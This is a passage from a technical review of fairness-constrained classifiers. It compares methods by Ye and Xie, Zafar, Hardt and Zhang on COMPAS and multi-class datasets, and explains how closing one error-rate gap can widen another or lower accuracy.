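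The product zᵢuᵢ is awkward for optimisation software, so they replace it with a new variable sᵢ and four linear conditions:

sᵢ ≤ Mzᵢ, sᵢ ≤ uᵢ, sᵢ ≥ 0 and sᵢ ≥ uᵢ − M(1 − zᵢ).

M is a number at least as large as any possible shortfall. These conditions force sᵢ to equal 0 when zᵢ is 0 and uᵢ when zᵢ is 1. Commercial solvers can then find the best classifier for moderate amounts of data. One yes-or-no variable per person is too many for large datasets, so for those Ye and Xie alternate between choosing z with the classifier held fixed and retraining the classifier on the people chosen. This is faster but only approximately optimal.

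Rouzot and colleagues also write fairness conditions as linear constraints in an integer program. Their formulation handles more than two classes from the start, but they report results only for statistical parity.

### What closing a gap cost in binary tests

Zafar and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and on the records of 5,278 defendants assessed with COMPAS. All the tests used two labels, and the limits were all on false positive or false negative rates, which measure misclassification per label. Zafar and colleagues also formulated a limit on the overall misclassification rate but did not test it.

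The results depend on how the two gaps relate to each other. In the table, a negative gap means that the rate is higher in the second group:

| Data | Limit on | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: classifier favours one group | Nothing | 0.78 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| | False positives | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Invented: one group is harder to classify | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
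| | False positives | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| | False negatives | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| | Both | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS: Black and white defendants | Nothing | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| | Both | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |

When the classifier favours one group, it wrongly predicts 1 too often for that group and −1 too often for the other. Moving the boundary to correct either problem also corrects the other, but lowers accuracy by three points.

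In the second case, the classifier makes more mistakes of both kinds on the harder group. Limiting only the false negative gap made the classifier predict 1 more often for this group. The false negative gap fell from 0.14 to 0.04, but the false positive gap rose from 0.25 to 0.55. Since the two labels are equally common in this data, the pooled misclassification gap rose from about 0.20 to about 0.30. Closing both gaps lowered accuracy by 11 points, compared with 3 points for closing either one alone.

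When designers limit the gap on only a few "sensitive" labels, the mistakes removed from those labels can reappear on any of the others.

The COMPAS data resemble the easier case, and the limits reduce accuracy by less than one point. As with COMPAS's own scores, the two gaps nearly cancel in the unconstrained classifier's pooled error rates, which are about 33% for Black defendants and 34% for white defendants, so a designer who limited only the pooled gap would have had nothing to correct.

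The method didn't fully remove the COMPAS gaps. Zafar and colleagues think the small training set of 2,639 people is the likely reason. Different base rates could also explain the remaining gaps, since 52% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in this data reoffended. Because the averages run over whole groups, a covariance of zero would leave Black defendants with more serious false positives and white defendants with more serious false negatives. The remaining gaps of 0.03 and −0.11 are in these directions.

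The comparison method, from Hardt and colleagues, leaves the trained classifier unchanged and sets separate thresholds for each group. It brought both COMPAS gaps to −0.01 and reduced accuracy to 0.645, so closing the last part of the gaps lowered accuracy more than closing the first part.

That method requires knowing each person's group when a decision is made, which the law may forbid. On the first synthetic dataset in the table, Zafar and colleagues' classifier with access to the group reached an accuracy of 0.80, with gaps of at most 0.02. Its accuracy was 0.75 without that access.

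Access to group membership also made it easier for a classifier to replace one error gap with another. On a third synthetic dataset, the unconstrained classifier had a false positive gap of 0.19 and no false negative gap. With a limit on false positives, the classifier that could use group membership removed the false positive gap without losing accuracy, but it created a false negative gap of 0.25. The classifier that couldn't use group membership kept the false negative rates equal but lost five points of accuracy.

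### Correcting a classifier with many labels

Multi-class methods have mostly targeted fairness criteria other than the overall misclassification rate. Putzel and Lee adjusted the predictions of trained classifiers, with the disappointing results on new data described earlier. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method of Alghamdi and colleagues multiplies a classifier's predicted probabilities by factors that depend on the group, while keeping the new probabilities as close as possible to the old ones.

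Zhang and colleagues themselves go further and derive what the most accurate classifier looks like under a given fairness limit. Their general formula covers every criterion that one can write as a linear condition on the groups' confusion matrices, including accuracy parity and multi-class equal opportunity. For per-label misclassification rates, it gives each label j the score

Σₐ w(a,j) × P(A = a, Y = j | X = x),

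and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. With every weight w(a,j) equal to 1, this is simply the most probable label. A fairness limit raises the weight for groups and labels with too many mistakes and lowers it for others.

Suppose an older patient has a 45% chance of being an urgent case, a 40% chance of being an emergency and a 15% chance of being routine. An unconstrained classifier predicts "urgent". If it misses more emergencies among older patients than the limit allows, the designer might raise the weight on "emergency" for that group to 1.2. The score for "emergency" then becomes 0.48, and the prediction changes to "emergency". Enforcing the limit this way catches more emergencies among older patients but mislabels some of those with urgent conditions.

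For the pooled rate, the formula allows only one weight per group, w(a), because the criterion doesn't distinguish between labels. If the classifier knows the patient's group, any positive weight multiplies all three scores by the same number, so the classifier still picks the most probable label. To close the gap, the weight of the better-served group has to fall to zero. Right and wrong answers then score the same, and the classifier can pick less probable labels just often enough to raise that group's error rate to the other group's. This optimal solution is the levelling down that critics of equal error rates warn about.

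The result is less bleak if the classifier doesn't know the group. Suppose a person's features fit two equally large groups, a and b, equally well:

| Label | Probability of being in a with this label | Probability of being in b with this label | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Urgent | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
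| Emergency | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Giving more weight to group a changes the answer from "urgent" to "routine", which is right more often for members of a and less often for members of b. The designer is helping the worse-served group at the expense of the other, which someone could reasonably defend. The extent to which such trade-offs are possible depends on how much the groups' features overlap.

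Enforcing equalized odds requires a weight for every pair of true and predicted labels in each group, to discourage particular mistakes. Enforcing demographic parity raises or lowers a label's score regardless of the true label.

Zhang and colleagues turn the formula into two methods, neither of which needs to know a person's group when making a decision. The first alternates between training the classifier with the weights as penalties and adjusting the weights wherever a gap exceeds the tolerance. The second takes a trained classifier and fits only the weights, using another model to estimate a person's probable group. They prove that the gap in the corrected classifier exceeds the tolerance by an amount that grows with the errors in both models, so a poor estimate of group membership weakens the guarantee.

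They tested the methods on four datasets:

| Dataset | Size | Labels | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | More than 45,000 people | Two income levels | Sex |
| ENEM, a Brazilian college entrance exam | About 1.4 million people | Five bands of exam scores | Race |
| ACSIncome, US census data | 1,664,500 people | Five income bands | Five racial groups |
| CelebA, photographs of faces | About 200,000 images | Four combinations of smiling or not and having a big nose or not | Age |

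On each dataset, they trained on 60% of the data, tested on the rest, and compared their methods with seven others under demographic parity, multi-class equal opportunity and equalized odds. They plotted how accuracy changed as the permitted fairness gap shrank. Overall, their methods were more accurate than the others at a given gap, most clearly among methods that act during training. Tightening the limit usually reduced accuracy, although accuracy sometimes rose under equalized odds on the Adult dataset.

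Using both methods together brought little benefit. Zhang and colleagues trained with a limit until the gap fell below a set level and then corrected the finished classifier, and the combination usually performed between the two methods alone. They left out competing methods that need group membership at decision time or handle only one criterion, including the parity method of Denis and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is best for someone who is allowed to use group membership and wants only parity.

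The experiments that test multi-class equal opportunity also test equal per-label misclassification. Zhang and colleagues include accuracy parity in their theory but not among the criteria in their main comparison. Ye and Xie's training method is the only one described here that is built mainly around the pooled rate.

Several of these multi-class tasks are also artificial. The exam and income bands divide a continuous quantity, and the CelebA labels combine two unrelated yes-or-no attributes. In the banded tasks, a method can close the per-label gap while placing one group's members further from their correct band.
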